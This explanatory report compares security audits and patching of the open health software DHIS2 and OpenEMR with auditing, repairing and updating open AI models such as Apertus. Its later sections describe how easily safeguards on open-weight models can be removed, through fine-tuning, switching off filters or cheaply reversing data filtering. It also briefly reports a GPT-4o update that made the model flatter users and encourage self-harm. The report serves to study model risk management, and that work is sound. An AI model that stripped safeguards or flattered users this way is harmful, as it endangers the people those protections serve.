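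The source code review produced seven findings, none of high or critical severity. One was that DHIS2 stored whatever users typed without cleaning it first. It relied on its web framework to make any hidden code harmless on screen, but this protection might fail if another developer's add-on used a different framework. The auditors moved the details of another finding, on outdated encryption, to a private annex.

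The penetration test, in November and December 2023, found more serious problems. The auditors give a total of 10 high or medium vulnerabilities, but their table lists 13, with one scored high and twelve medium. They labelled one of the medium-scored vulnerabilities "critical" because a user could upload a PDF containing code that would run in other people's browsers.

The auditors printed the steward's replies to those 13 items in a table. The Oslo team promised fixes or opened a ticket for four. It called one a false positive, though it agreed to remove a piece of encrypted data, and it could not reproduce another. It considered two outside its control because they depended on how each ministry set up its server. The table shows no reply to the other five, including the only one rated high severity. The auditors thought the high-severity issues came largely from how people deploy DHIS2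 rather than from faults in its core.

In July 2024 the Guardian Project added a statement that the DHIS2 team had been working on the recommendations and had addressed the key security issues. It said it was awaiting a formal update. UNICEF's *DHIS2 "The Open Platform"* reports more cautiously that the team had made some fixes and received the recommendations "warmly". Neither source lists which of the 13 items the team had closed, so a ministry deciding whether to trust the software would have had to search the project's public tickets one by one.

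The auditors also found that the Oslo team had no direct access to earlier security audits of its own software. Ministries and other users had commissioned those audits for their own installations, and the team saw the findings only when somebody asked it to confirm them. This is a costly form of free riding, because ten ministries might each pay an auditor to find the same flaw in the core, and the team might still not hear about it.

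A favourable audit also did not mean that the code was free of serious flaws. DHIS2 later issued an emergency fix for a critical flaw in version 40, the release line the Guardian Project had examined, and fixed the same flaw in version 41. A logged-in attacker could have used a doctored app to run commands on the server. DHIS2's notices credit Cure53, a Berlin security firm. Cure53's reference number for the flaw, UIO-01-020, suggests a separate audit for the University of Oslo with at least 20 findings.

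OSV's *CVE-2026-55084* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records another vulnerability in DHIS2, published in July 2026. It was an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker insert database commands into an ordinary request. The fixes go back to version 37, so the flaw was probably in the code that the Guardian Project tested. The auditors had warned that a fully custom audit was beyond their budget and recommended continued scanning, which seems right after any single audit, even a good one.

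### Two audits of OpenEMR

In 2018 a London group called Project Insecurity carried out the best-known early audit of OpenEMR without being commissioned. The group chose to study medical record systems because so many health organisations had suffered data breaches. According to The HIPAA Journal's *More Than 20 Serious Vulnerabilities in OpenEMR Platform Patched*, it began with OpenEMR because the system was widely used and its open code was easy to test without legal trouble. As supporters of openness say it does, it let strangers examine the software without asking. The group also offered security testing as a service, so the publicity was probably useful to it.

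The group found 23 flaws in OpenEMR, 15 of them of high severity, according to SecurityWeek's *Serious OpenEMR Flaws Expose Medical Records*. SC Magazine's *Health care software OpenEMR patched after discovery of bugs threatening patient records* gives the figures as 22 and 17. The simplest flaw took almost no skill to exploit. A visitor could open the patient portal's registration page, edit the web address and reach pages that should have required a login, including patient records. Nine flaws allowed SQL injection and four allowed an attacker to run commands on the server. The group told the developers on 7 July, and they released a patch on 20 July. Brady Miller, who led the project, told HCB News that the community was "very thankful".

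An AI tool found the next large batch of flaws. AISLE, which sells the tool for finding and fixing software flaws, began running it on OpenEMR in mid-December 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it found 39, of which 38 received CVE identifiers, the public reference numbers for individual vulnerabilities. AISLE lists all 38, which divide as follows.

| Kind of flaw | Critical | High | Medium | Total |
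|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect authorisation | 1 | 11 | 12 | 24 |
| Cross-site scripting | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| SQL injection | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Path traversal | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Session that fails to expire | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Authorisation flaws let people see or change records they have no right to. One flaw let an app with permission to see one patient's care team get the care teams of every patient. OpenEMR already had code to filter by patient, but the program never called it. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker plant code that runs in another user's browser, and in several of these cases a patient could have planted code that ran in a clinician's browser. Path traversal lets a user reach files outside the folder they are supposed to see. The critical authorisation flaw scored 10 out of 10 for severity. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-24898* (2026), any visitor could obtain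 a clinic's access tokens for an outside messaging service without logging in.

AISLE's tool drafted a fix for every flaw. The OpenEMR developers used the company's patch for one of the SQL injections and adapted its proposals for other flaws. Most of the fixes came out in version 8.0.0 on 11 February 2026, about four weeks after the first reports, and the rest in three patches in March. Version 8.0 holds a US federal certification that covers privacy and security, but the release still contained flaws that its developers knew about and had not yet fixed.

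AISLE's account deserves some caution, because finding these flaws advertises its product. In the headline of a press release, AISLE (2026) calls all 38 "critical", but it gives only three that rating in its own list. AISLE also contrasts its 38 with the 23 that a human team found in 2018, but the software had changed in eight years and a count depends on how finely the problems are divided. The findings still look solid, since OpenEMR's developers patched every one. SecurityWeek's *38 Vulnerabilities Found in OpenEMR Medical Software* reports that more than 200 flaws have been recorded in the software over the past decade. SecurityWeek knew of no public report that anyone had exploited them.

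These cases support a narrower belief than the one about many eyes, namely that open code gets a thorough inspection when somebody has a particular reason to arrange one. UNICEF was choosing software, Project Insecurity was worried about breaches, AISLE had a product to sell, and the Oslo students needed degrees. No group of ministries or clinics paid for a regular audit of the version they all shared. OpenEMR's developers now use AISLE's tool to check new code before release, which is the closest either project comes to routine inspection. That arrangement depends on AISLE, which the AI company Cohere bought in November 2026.

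However, if an automated tool can examine an entire medical record system in a few weeks, one motivated supplier can do the searching that a scattered community didn't. Attackers can search the same public code with such tools, so a steward that isn't looking for flaws is worse off than it was in 2018.

### What an audit of a model can test

An auditor can learn different things from a model's outputs, training data and weights, but she can't read the model line by line as she could OpenEMR's code.

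Testing outputs requires the least access. For the nurses' model, pharmacists could write 300 dosing questions and mark the answers, but a perfect score would not rule out a fault. If the fault affects one in 100 questions of the kind nurses ask, a random set of 300 would miss it about 5% of the time. If it involves only a few rare drugs and affects one question in 1,000, the same test would miss it about 74% of the time. A service that answered 10,000 such questions a day would then give about ten wrong doses a day. The pharmacists would need roughly 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

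Those figures hold only if the test resembles real use. A test in English tells us little about answers in Chichewa, and nurses abbreviate, misspell and leave things out. People who want to misuse a model keep trying until something works, rather than asking questions at random. Passing a test therefore puts an upper limit on how common a fault can be under the test's conditions, but doesn't show that the fault is absent.

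Access to the training data makes the search less random, because an auditor who finds the faulty passages can write questions about the drugs they mention. She could also check whether the test questions were in the training data, in which case a high score might only reflect memorization. She can't tell from the data what the model learned from a passage, so she would still need to test the outputs.

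An auditor who has a model's weights can run as many tests as her budget allows, without the developer's permission, and can measure how much fine-tuning it takes to remove a safeguard. Researchers can link some patterns inside a model to particular behaviour, but they have no method for finding all of a model's faults by inspecting its weights.

Full openness therefore improves on open weights mainly by letting testers target their tests and explain the results. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the first version of the Swiss model, lists weights, data recipes, evaluation suites and training records, all released "to support independent audit". CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre, also emphasises in its announcement of version 1.5 that researchers and public institutions can inspect the model. DHIS2 was likewise open to inspection for years before UNICEF had a reason to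 inspect it.

### What public models have published about safety

According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the Apertus team first trains the model to behave safely with users who mean no harm, while tracking how often it refuses reasonable requests. The team then runs each release candidate through standard safety and security tests. Finally, people examine the candidate by hand and can block its release, and independent outsiders get early access.

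The team used only three safety tests to guide its training: BBQ, which measures social bias; ToxiGen, which measures hateful language; and WMDP, which measures knowledge useful for making weapons. It held back the rest, which is good practice because developers learn little from a test if they adjust the model until it passes. The team also keeps its criteria for manual examination secret, arguing that they could help people with bad intentions. That is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the last and probably most important check on a model whose main selling point is openness.

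When the Allen Institute released the first version of OLMo in 2024, it published ToxiGen results for each stage of training. The base model with 7 billion weights produced toxic text about 81% of the time. Fine-tuning on example conversations reduced this to about 14%, and further training on preferred answers brought it below 2%. This is a large improvement, but the test covers only one set of English prompts about particular groups of people. The institute also released the base model, so anyone could download the version without this later training.

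Other public models have come with less. The documentation for EuroLLM's 9-billion-parameter model warned that its developers had not aligned it to human preferences and that it might produce harmful or false statements. A plain warning is more useful than a weak test that reassures people, but it leaves all the testing to the user.

None of these tests would catch the dosing fault. They measure harms that worry developers everywhere, such as hate speech and weapons, while a health ministry mostly needs to know whether the answers are right. In 2025 the Apertus team listed field studies with professionals across languages and sectors as future work. Such studies would come much closer to what the nurses need, but would cost more than another standard test.

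Outsiders have examined Apertus to some extent. Three months after the first release, Ibrahim (2025) reported in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* that the model reproduced biases already present in large commercial systems. Publishing the data had not removed these biases, but it does let researchers look for their source.

### Where to report a flaw in a model

A nurse who notices a wrong dose in a model's answer needs somewhere to report it. By well-established custom, the finder of a software flaw tells the steward privately, the steward prepares a fix, and both then publish under a CVE number. All 38 of the OpenEMR flaws followed roughly that process. A wrong dose doesn't fit it easily, because CVE numbers are for security weaknesses and the model can give a bad answer without being attacked.

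Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed an equivalent for AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They want standard forms for reporting flaws and rules of conduct for the people who look for them. Developers would run disclosure programmes covering more than security and promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. Since the same flaw often appears in several models, they also want a way to pass each report to everyone it might affect. For public models, this last proposal matters most. The nurse would probably tell her ministry, which might correct its own derivative without thinking to tell the university or the other ministries that built on the same weights.

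The best-documented trial on a model of this kind involved OLMo. *To Err is AI* (McGregor and colleagues, 2025) describes an event in August 2024 at which 495 hackers looked for flaws in the model. A panel from OLMo's safety programme judged the reports and paid cash to people who showed that the documentation needed to disclose something about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards. Successful reports therefore changed the documentation but not the model's weights. The event was possible because the organisers had staff to read the submissions, and an open invitation lasting for years would need such staff throughout.

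Apertus has a different source of information in user feedback. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, will share feedback that users of its AI assistant volunteer, so that the researchers can improve the model. This should bring in many more observations than a hacking event. But the feedback will come from customers of one hosted service, so it would not include nurses using a ministry's own copy of the model.

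The model's documentation, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, also has sections on limitations and contact. DHIS2's policy goes further than a contact address by specifying what a report must contain, how soon the finder can expect a reply and when they may publish. A public model's maintainers could adopt similar rules at little cost, but it would be expensive to employ someone who can tell whether a reported answer is a rare slip or a sign of a wider fault.

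### Who has a legal duty to look and to report

European law now covers both software stewards and model developers. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, creates a category called the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to open software intended for commercial use, without selling it as a manufacturer would. Stewards are typically foundations that support widely used programs, but a university could be one if companies build on its software.

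Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers. They must have a written security policy that encourages people to report vulnerabilities, and must cooperate with the authorities. If they are involved in developing the software and learn that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in it, they must report that too. Manufacturers must send a first warning about such a flaw within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They have had to report since 11 September 2026. The article on stewards applies with most of the rest of the Act from 11 December 2027, and authorities cannot fine stewards for breaking it.

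These duties would have made little difference in the cases above. They don't require a steward to commission an audit, or to report a flaw to the authorities unless it is known to have been exploited. None of AISLE's 38 findings is publicly known to have been. The Act fits models even less well. It defines software as computer code, and it is doubtful that a file of weights counts. It also defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which excludes a model's tendency to give a nurse the wrong dose when no attacker is involved.

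Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models already on the market by then, such as the first EuroLLM releases, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Some people who modify a model take on duties of their own.

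An open model is exempt from the first two duties if its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public and its licence allows anyone to use, change and share it. It must still have the copyright policy and the summary. Apertus published its summary in July 2026. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) graded it in August, giving the whole document 87 out of 100 for transparency and 84 for usefulness, but the general information section scored below 48 for clarity. This outside review checked the paperwork and didn't test the model's behaviour.

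The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Whether or not the weights are open, developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights. Its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and added 2 trillion for version 1.5. At six operations per weight per token, a common estimate, the training took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, some 30% below the threshold.

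A public model near the frontier, of the kind Sieker and colleagues want, would almost certainly cross that threshold. For today's public models, the Act does not require providers to test for wrong answers or report them. Separate rules apply to AI systems in certain high-risk uses, but they bind whoever supplies or runs the system in Europe. Neither law covers a health ministry in Malawi that adapts a Swiss model for its own clinics, or the mistakes its nurses find.

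## How a flaw in a released model can be fixed

When someone reports a flaw in OpenEMR, its developers can usually find the lines of code responsible. When they fixed the flaw that exposed every patient's care team, the program already contained code to limit the results to one patient, so they mainly had to make sure it ran. They could then test the repair by requesting one patient's care team and checking that nobody else's came back. Patches sometimes break other features, but a developer can see which parts of the program use the changed lines and test those again.

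A model calculates each word from a very large number of weights, which also help to produce its answers on other subjects, so there are no separate lines of code to correct when it gives a wrong dose. Adjusting the weights to fix a child's dose might also change an adult's dose, or make answers worse in another language. The steward also has less to test a correction against. OpenEMR's developers can state exactly who may see a care team, but nobody can list every question a nurse might ask with its right answer.

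Fixes for a flaw in a released model range from rewording its instructions to retraining it. Whether a fix stays in place after release depends largely on what the person with the weights wants. A ministry will keep a fix that works, but someone who wants help with a weapon will remove it. Most of the relevant experiments study attempts to remove safeguards, so applying their results to a flaw such as a dosing error is partly inference.

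Suppose the pharmacists find that the nurses' model makes its dosing mistake only in Chichewa, which most Malawians speak, and not in English. A child who should get 100 mg three times a day would get 300 mg each time.

### Repairs that leave the weights alone

The easiest fix is to change the instructions that the ministry's software puts before every question. The ministry could instruct the model to state the daily total, the number of doses and the amount of each dose, in that order. It could also paste in the relevant rows of its own dosing table, so that the model can take the figure from the table instead of relying on its training. Either change might take an afternoon.

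*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that supplying a model with missing facts helps. The researchers trained models on data from which they had removed text related to dangerous biology, then asked them 1,000 multiple-choice questions, with and without a passage containing the answer. The models still did well when they had the passage. This is a weakness of removing data as a safeguard against biological weapons, but it suggests that a model with poor recall of doses could still use a good dosage table.

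The nurses' case is harder than that test because their software would have to find the right rows, and the model would have to connect a question in Chichewa with a table probably written in English. Fitting a long dosing table into the prompt is less of a problem, because the model can take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as the first version, according to *Apertus v1.5 8B*. But the model may not always follow its instructions, and another ministry that downloads the same weights won't get those instructions.

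A filter is more dependable because it works even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. An input filter could recognise questions about children's doses and send them to a pharmacist. An output filter could pick out the drug, the child's weight and the amount, compare them with a table, and block the answer of 300 mg because the limit is 100 mg. It would work whatever caused the mistake, and programmers could test it like any other software.

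The filter would have to recognise drug names and units as nurses write them in Chichewa, and it would catch only the errors its rules cover. François and colleagues mention transcription tools that have put made-up treatments into patients' records. A dose table wouldn't stop a made-up treatment if its dose were normal.

A separate model that checks whether each answer makes sense for its question could catch more kinds of error, but false alarms could make it hard to use. The service described earlier gives ten wrong doses in 10,000 answers a day. If a checker caught 90% of the errors and wrongly flagged 2% of the correct answers, it would stop nine wrong doses and about 200 correct answers. Only about one alarm in 23 would be real, and nurses might start ignoring them. A checker that learned from the same small stock of Chichewa text might also share the original model's mistake. For doses,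 a plain table is probably the better first check, with a second model for problems that no table covers.

All three remedies last only as long as whoever runs the model keeps them in place, so they do little to prevent misuse once the weights are public. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with the weights can easily switch off a filter outside the model.

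### The output filter promised for Apertus

The developers of Apertus planned to maintain a filter of this sort, though for privacy rather than accuracy. A model may repeat personal details from its training data, and the people concerned can ask its developers to delete them. Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*, the documentation for the larger model of the first version, told users to look out for an output filter that would reflect these requests, and strongly advised downloading and applying it every six months.

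A thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, also titled *Apertus*, quotes the terms. The developers would regularly supply a file of hash values, short codes calculated from pieces of text, which can identify a name or address without printing it. The user's software would calculate codes for the model's output in the same way and remove any text whose code matched one in the file.

The terms made each user an independent "controller" of any personal data, legally responsible for how they handle it. Users also had to protect ETH Zurich and EPFL against claims arising from their use of the model. One participant in the thread argued that anyone who got an unmodified copy from another user, under the model's open licence, would not have to accept these terms. That person might also never hear about the filter.

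The filter doesn't seem to have been released. The documentation for both the first version and version 1.5, released in July 2026, still states that none is available. By then the team had changed its plan. It now aims to handle deletion requests by updating the filters on its training data and releasing new weights at least twice a year, and it advises users to download the new weights every six months. The first of these releases is due by about January 2027.

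Switching to new weights would be much more work for a ministry than replacing a filter file, because it would have to repeat the fine-tuning. A filter file only examines output, so it would work with any derivative of the model, and the ministry could replace it in minutes.

They might not remove the personal details either. The team made version 1.5 by training version 1.0 further instead of starting again. If it makes the next version the same way, keeping someone's address out of the new data won't necessarily erase what the model learned from the old data. The promised filter would probably also miss misspelt names, because a misspelling produces a different code. A list of codes couldn't correct doses, because 300 mg may be wrong for one child and right for another.

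### Repairs to the weights

Fine-tuning on corrected examples is usually the cheapest way to change the model itself. Pharmacists could write several hundred Chichewa questions with the right doses, covering many drugs and ways of asking. Engineers would mix in ordinary questions so that the model kept its other skills. Training would then adjust the weights in small steps to make the right answers more likely. Afterwards, the engineers could ask the old and new versions the same few thousand questions and use software to find every dose that had changed, so the pharmacists would only have to check those.

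Realistic examples may be harder to get than computing power. Tan and colleagues observe that records of how people use open models are scattered among the organisations that run them, so the models' developers learn less from failures. Some feedback still reaches developers. *Apertus 1.5* describes the new version as incorporating feedback on the first, although this doesn't show that any particular fault was fixed.

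Fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behaviour, as it did with OLMo's toxic output, but the change may be shallow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, cites the argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. If a dosing correction works the same way, the model might answer correctly when a question resembles the fine-tuning examples, but repeat the old mistake when a nurse words it differently.

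Later training can also remove a wrapper by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's internal processing of a chosen topic. It worked well at first but quickly lost its effect when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text. A ministry that fine-tuned a corrected model on its own guidelines could lose the dosing correction in much the same way. The steward could reduce this risk by publishing the corrected examples as well as the corrected weights, so that the ministry could add them to its fine-tuning data.

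Editing has the narrower aim of changing individual facts that a model has learned. Researchers either change the weights that seem to hold a fact or train the model on documents that state a different one. Casper and colleagues report that both kinds of edit often fail to carry over to related questions, can disrupt other things the model has learned, and are hard to make in large numbers.

O'Brien and colleagues tried the second approach by adding biology papers rewritten with false information to the training data. They found no convincing evidence that this worked better than removing the real papers, and it often raised the models' scores on tests of the knowledge the researchers wanted to suppress. They suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well on multiple-choice questions. Editing also suits the dosing fault poorly because the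 model misreads a whole class of questions, so engineers could correct one drug after another without fixing the cause.

Unlearning is meant to remove a model's knowledge of a subject. It would be the wrong remedy for the nurses, who need the model's knowledge of doses, and it has not worked well against misuse. Casper and colleagues find that, in independent tests, a few hundred steps of further training are enough to undo the best methods, including those designed to survive such training. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

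The most thorough repair is to correct the training data and train the model again. *Deep Ignorance* provides good evidence that changing the data changes what a model learns. The filtered models had the same design and amount of training as the unfiltered one, but they scored no better than chance on one version of the test about the removed subject. Ordinary later training didn't restore the knowledge, so a correction made this way should survive a ministry's fine-tuning better than a wrapper would.

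To fix the dosing fault, the steward would first have to find out what was wrong with the training data. Some Chichewa leaflets may confuse daily totals with single doses, in which case the team could correct or remove them. It is at least as likely that the model was trained on almost no medical Chichewa, and the team would then need to find or commission new text. With open data, the team can check which is true before spending anything on training. Apertus also publishes checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, so its team might be able to restart from a point before the faulty text came in. However the team retrains, the result is in effect a new model, and the pharmacists would have to repeat all their tests.

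The last remedy is to withdraw the model, which requires little work but also removes its benefits. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI returned everyone to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

The ministry has more control over its own service than the steward does and can withdraw part of that service. It could block Chichewa questions about children's doses on the day it learned of the fault and send nurses back to their printed tables. It could then add the output check, fine-tune on corrected examples, and leave any retraining to the steward's next version. In this order, safety doesn't depend on the remedies whose effects are hardest to predict.

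### Keeping dangerous material out before release

If a model contains too much information about making weapons, its developers have to fix this before release. Removing the relevant text from the training data has worked best so far.

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, did this with models of 6.9 billion weights trained on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed any document with at least two terms from a list linked to dangerous biology, which was about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. A gentler version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final phase and keep the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

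They then tried to teach the filtered models the material left out of their training. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. That is a large improvement, but still a small obstacle. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text.

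O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the real obstacle. They note that even a much less dangerous set of research materials on such subjects cost more than $200,000 to make. But a dataset is as easy to copy as a model, so only the first group to make one would have to pay for it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, go further and argue that the filtered models' apparent durability has little to do with the missing information.

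Filtering also has limits that more computing power won't remove. As the test with passages showed, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user supplies. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both supplied the information and trained the model further. Filtering seems to work for detailed knowledge, which comes from relatively few documents, but much less well for tendencies such as toxic language. Casper and colleagues add that it has worked better for whole fields of science than for niche topics, and that one attempt to use it on gpt-oss was ineffective.

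Later studies have tried to make filtering more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was trained on the filtered data and predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent figure was about one 30th. The effect of removing tokens grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging because the models that cause most concern are far larger.

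Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in protein models, which learn from protein sequences as language models learn from text. Removing viral proteins from the data made the models worse at predicting those proteins' properties but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. Restoring the lost ability cost only about $80, even in the largest model they tested.

In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi of EPFL combined filtering with a second measure, again using medicine as the stand-in. Martin Jaggi is also one of the developers of Apertus. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. They then measured how much training on medical articles each model needed to match an unfiltered one. The table gives the amounts in millions of tokens.

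| Method | 113 million weights | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Removing tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Removing documents, with suppression during training | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Suppression during training was about 20 times as durable as filtering alone in the largest model, while unlearning afterwards added little at any model size. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is roughly the length of 17 novels and about 0.01% of the model's original training data. The larger Apertus model has nearly 70 times as many weights as the largest model in this experiment, so the trend may not continue that far.

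The use of medicine as the stand-in also shows how a badly aimed filter could harm a health service. Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and their answers to common health questions were correct about a tenth as often as those of an unfiltered model. No steward would remove all of medicine from a model meant for nurses, but a filter for dangerous virology could also remove useful material on vaccines and outbreaks. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities in their models, but they excluded virology and medical genetics from those tests because the subjects overlapped too much with what they were trying to remove. A health ministry would need to test those subjects before relying on a filtered model.

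## Whether fixes reach the copies already in use

A steward's fix protects nobody until the people running the software or model install it. The Oslo team has dealt with this problem for more than a decade because ministries host DHIS2 themselves, so the team can only publish a fix and urge them to install it.

### One DHIS2 flaw and five repairs

In October 2021 the team disclosed a serious flaw in Tracker, the part of DHIS2 that follows individual patients over time. *CVE-2021-39179 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, describes an SQL injection that let a logged-in user read, edit or delete a system's data. The login requirement was less of a barrier than it sounds. In *Where There is No CISO*, Sæbø, Büttner and colleagues (2022), some of whom work on DHIS2, report that these systems often hold the details of tens of thousands of health workers, and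 that ministries usually have no process for closing the accounts of people who leave. Many of the ministries they help also have no chief information security officer (CISO).

The team fixed the flaw in five versions at once. It still supported three of them, 2.34 to 2.36, and it made special builds for 2.32 and 2.33, which it had stopped supporting. A ministry on any of the five could therefore get the fix without moving to a newer major version, which might have broken its own apps. Versions 2.31 and earlier did not have the flaw.

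For ministries that couldn't install the fix immediately, the team suggested temporarily blocking certain requests to two of the server's web addresses. Ministries that used Tracker couldn't do this and had no other simple stopgap, even though they were the ones storing individual patients' records.

Three days later, NVD's *CVE-2021-41187 Detail* recorded a related flaw and strongly recommended that everyone on versions 2.32 to 2.36 install the patches as soon as possible. In December, a flaw came to light in Log4j, a software library that DHIS2 and many other systems used. DHIS2's security team asked administrators to shut down their servers, change a setting and restart. It then issued patches, most of which it later replaced. The team had first suggested that servers with a recent version of Java might be safe, and had to correct this. An administrator who read the early notice and didn't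 check again could have left a server open to attack.

Staff in each country were responsible for the rest. Sæbø and colleagues found that very few country teams included anyone with a defined security role. In risk exercises in three countries, the highest-scoring risk was always dependence on one person who had all the knowledge and all the keys to the system. If a notice arrives while that person is on leave, the fix may have to wait.

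### Emergencies in 2017 and 2026

In March 2017 attackers around the world were exploiting a flaw in Struts, another library inside DHIS2, to run commands on servers. The Oslo team had a patch within 24 hours, but it had no formal process for such events and spent some time debating what to disclose. The lead developer, Øverland, then told administrators in *critical security vulnerability found* to upgrade immediately. He warned that their servers might already be compromised and that wiping them and reinstalling everything might be safest.

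The team wrote the fix in a day, but some ministries took months to install it, and for months the team heard of attacks on unpatched systems. In the breaches that Sæbø and colleagues know of, the attackers seem to have wanted the computers, for example to mine bitcoin, rather than the health data. The researchers can't be sure, because the servers usually had nothing to detect intruders.

The team was better prepared in 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55084* (2026), an entry published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute on 21 July, gives a newly disclosed database flaw a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The fixed builds for the oldest affected versions date from 9 June, so administrators had six weeks to act before the flaw was publicly described. DHIS2's release team had announced special builds for the same three old versions, probably to fix this flaw, while keeping the details private.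 Attackers could still have found the flaw in those six weeks, because DHIS2's code is public and they can compare the old and new code to see what changed.

Ministries on those old versions also had to be on the last ordinary release of their version before they could install the special build. The team limits these builds to fixes for critical problems, but it doesn't put them through regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken anything else, so ministries that have fallen behind get less thoroughly tested fixes.

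| Flaw | Made public | Versions with a fix | Stopgap offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struts library | March 2017 | 2.21 to 2.26 | None |
| Tracker database flaw | October 2021 | 2.32 to 2.36 | Block two addresses, if Tracker is not in use |
| Log4j library | December 2021 | 2.32 and 2.34 to 2.37 | Change a setting and restart |
| Database views | July 2026 | 2.37 to 2.39, and 40 to 43 | None |

DHIS2's forum listed the final release of version 40 (2.40 under the old numbering) in late June 2026, little more than two years after the Guardian Project reported on its audit of that version. A ministry that chose DHIS2 because of the audit would already have needed to move to a version the auditors hadn't examined.

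### How many ministries run old versions

There seems to be no published count of DHIS2 installations on unsupported versions, though some countries and organisations still use them, according to the project's archive of past releases. In the July 2017 mailing-list thread *Upgrading from 2.16*, for example, a user was planning to upgrade a system that was 11 versions behind the release scheduled for that June. The emergency patch four months earlier had covered no version older than 2.21.

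The steward has little way of knowing whether fixes reach the copies already in use. HISP Centre (2026), the University of Oslo centre that develops DHIS2, reports that the software reached 133 countries in 2025. According to its *Strategy Update 2026-2028*, its network of local support groups covers 89. O'Donnell (2026), who works at the centre, explains in *Claude code research experiment* that it learns how countries use DHIS2 mainly from what these groups and other users volunteer, and that some national systems run without the network's involvement. O'Donnell had an AI tool search the web for countries that use DHIS2 for cancer data, and it found moderate to strong evidence for eight that the centre had not been tracking.

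Version numbers are probably harder to collect than that. A ministry has no reason to publish its version number, and attackers could use an old one to work out which flaws to try. When the United States suddenly cut its aid in early 2025, the HISP Centre ran an informal survey to learn the status of each country's system. A steward that needs a survey to confirm that national systems are online is unlikely to know which patches each one has installed.

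Ministries often have good reasons to stay on an old version. A contributor to the forum thread *Upgrading MoH DHIS2 Version* cites the lack of a test server for trying the new version safely, and custom apps that stop working after an upgrade. PSI, a large health charity, upgrades its main system once a year, and the process takes about 12 weeks, according to its *DHIS2 upgrade process (Draft)* (2022). New releases can also introduce flaws. NVD's *CVE-2021-32704 Detail* describes another 2021 problem in Tracker that affected version 2.34.4 but not 2.34.3, so administrators who had stayed on 2.34.3 avoided it.

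The Oslo team has made it easier for users to keep up by releasing DHIS2 less often. In DHIS2's *release cycle*, published before June 2017, the team said it planned to cut releases from four a year to three, partly because users were lagging behind. It guaranteed security fixes for the latest three versions, so the change would extend support for each version from about nine months to a year. The team now publishes one major version a year and still supports three, according to DHIS2's upgrade guide for managers. A ministry therefore has three years before it must make a major upgrade, although it should still install smaller fixes regularly.

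### What happens to old versions of a model

If the university corrects the dosing fault and publishes new weights, the copies that people have already downloaded won't change. The old file will probably stay online too, because researchers need it to repeat earlier experiments and a ministry may need the exact version it tested.

The university can't easily correct several versions of its model, as the Oslo team did for five versions of DHIS2. Developers can put much the same code correction into several versions of DHIS2, and a ministry that installs it keeps its own data and settings. But a change that corrects one set of model weights may not have the same effect on another. The university would have to train and test a correction separately for each version it wanted to keep safe, and the ministry would have to do the same for its derivative.

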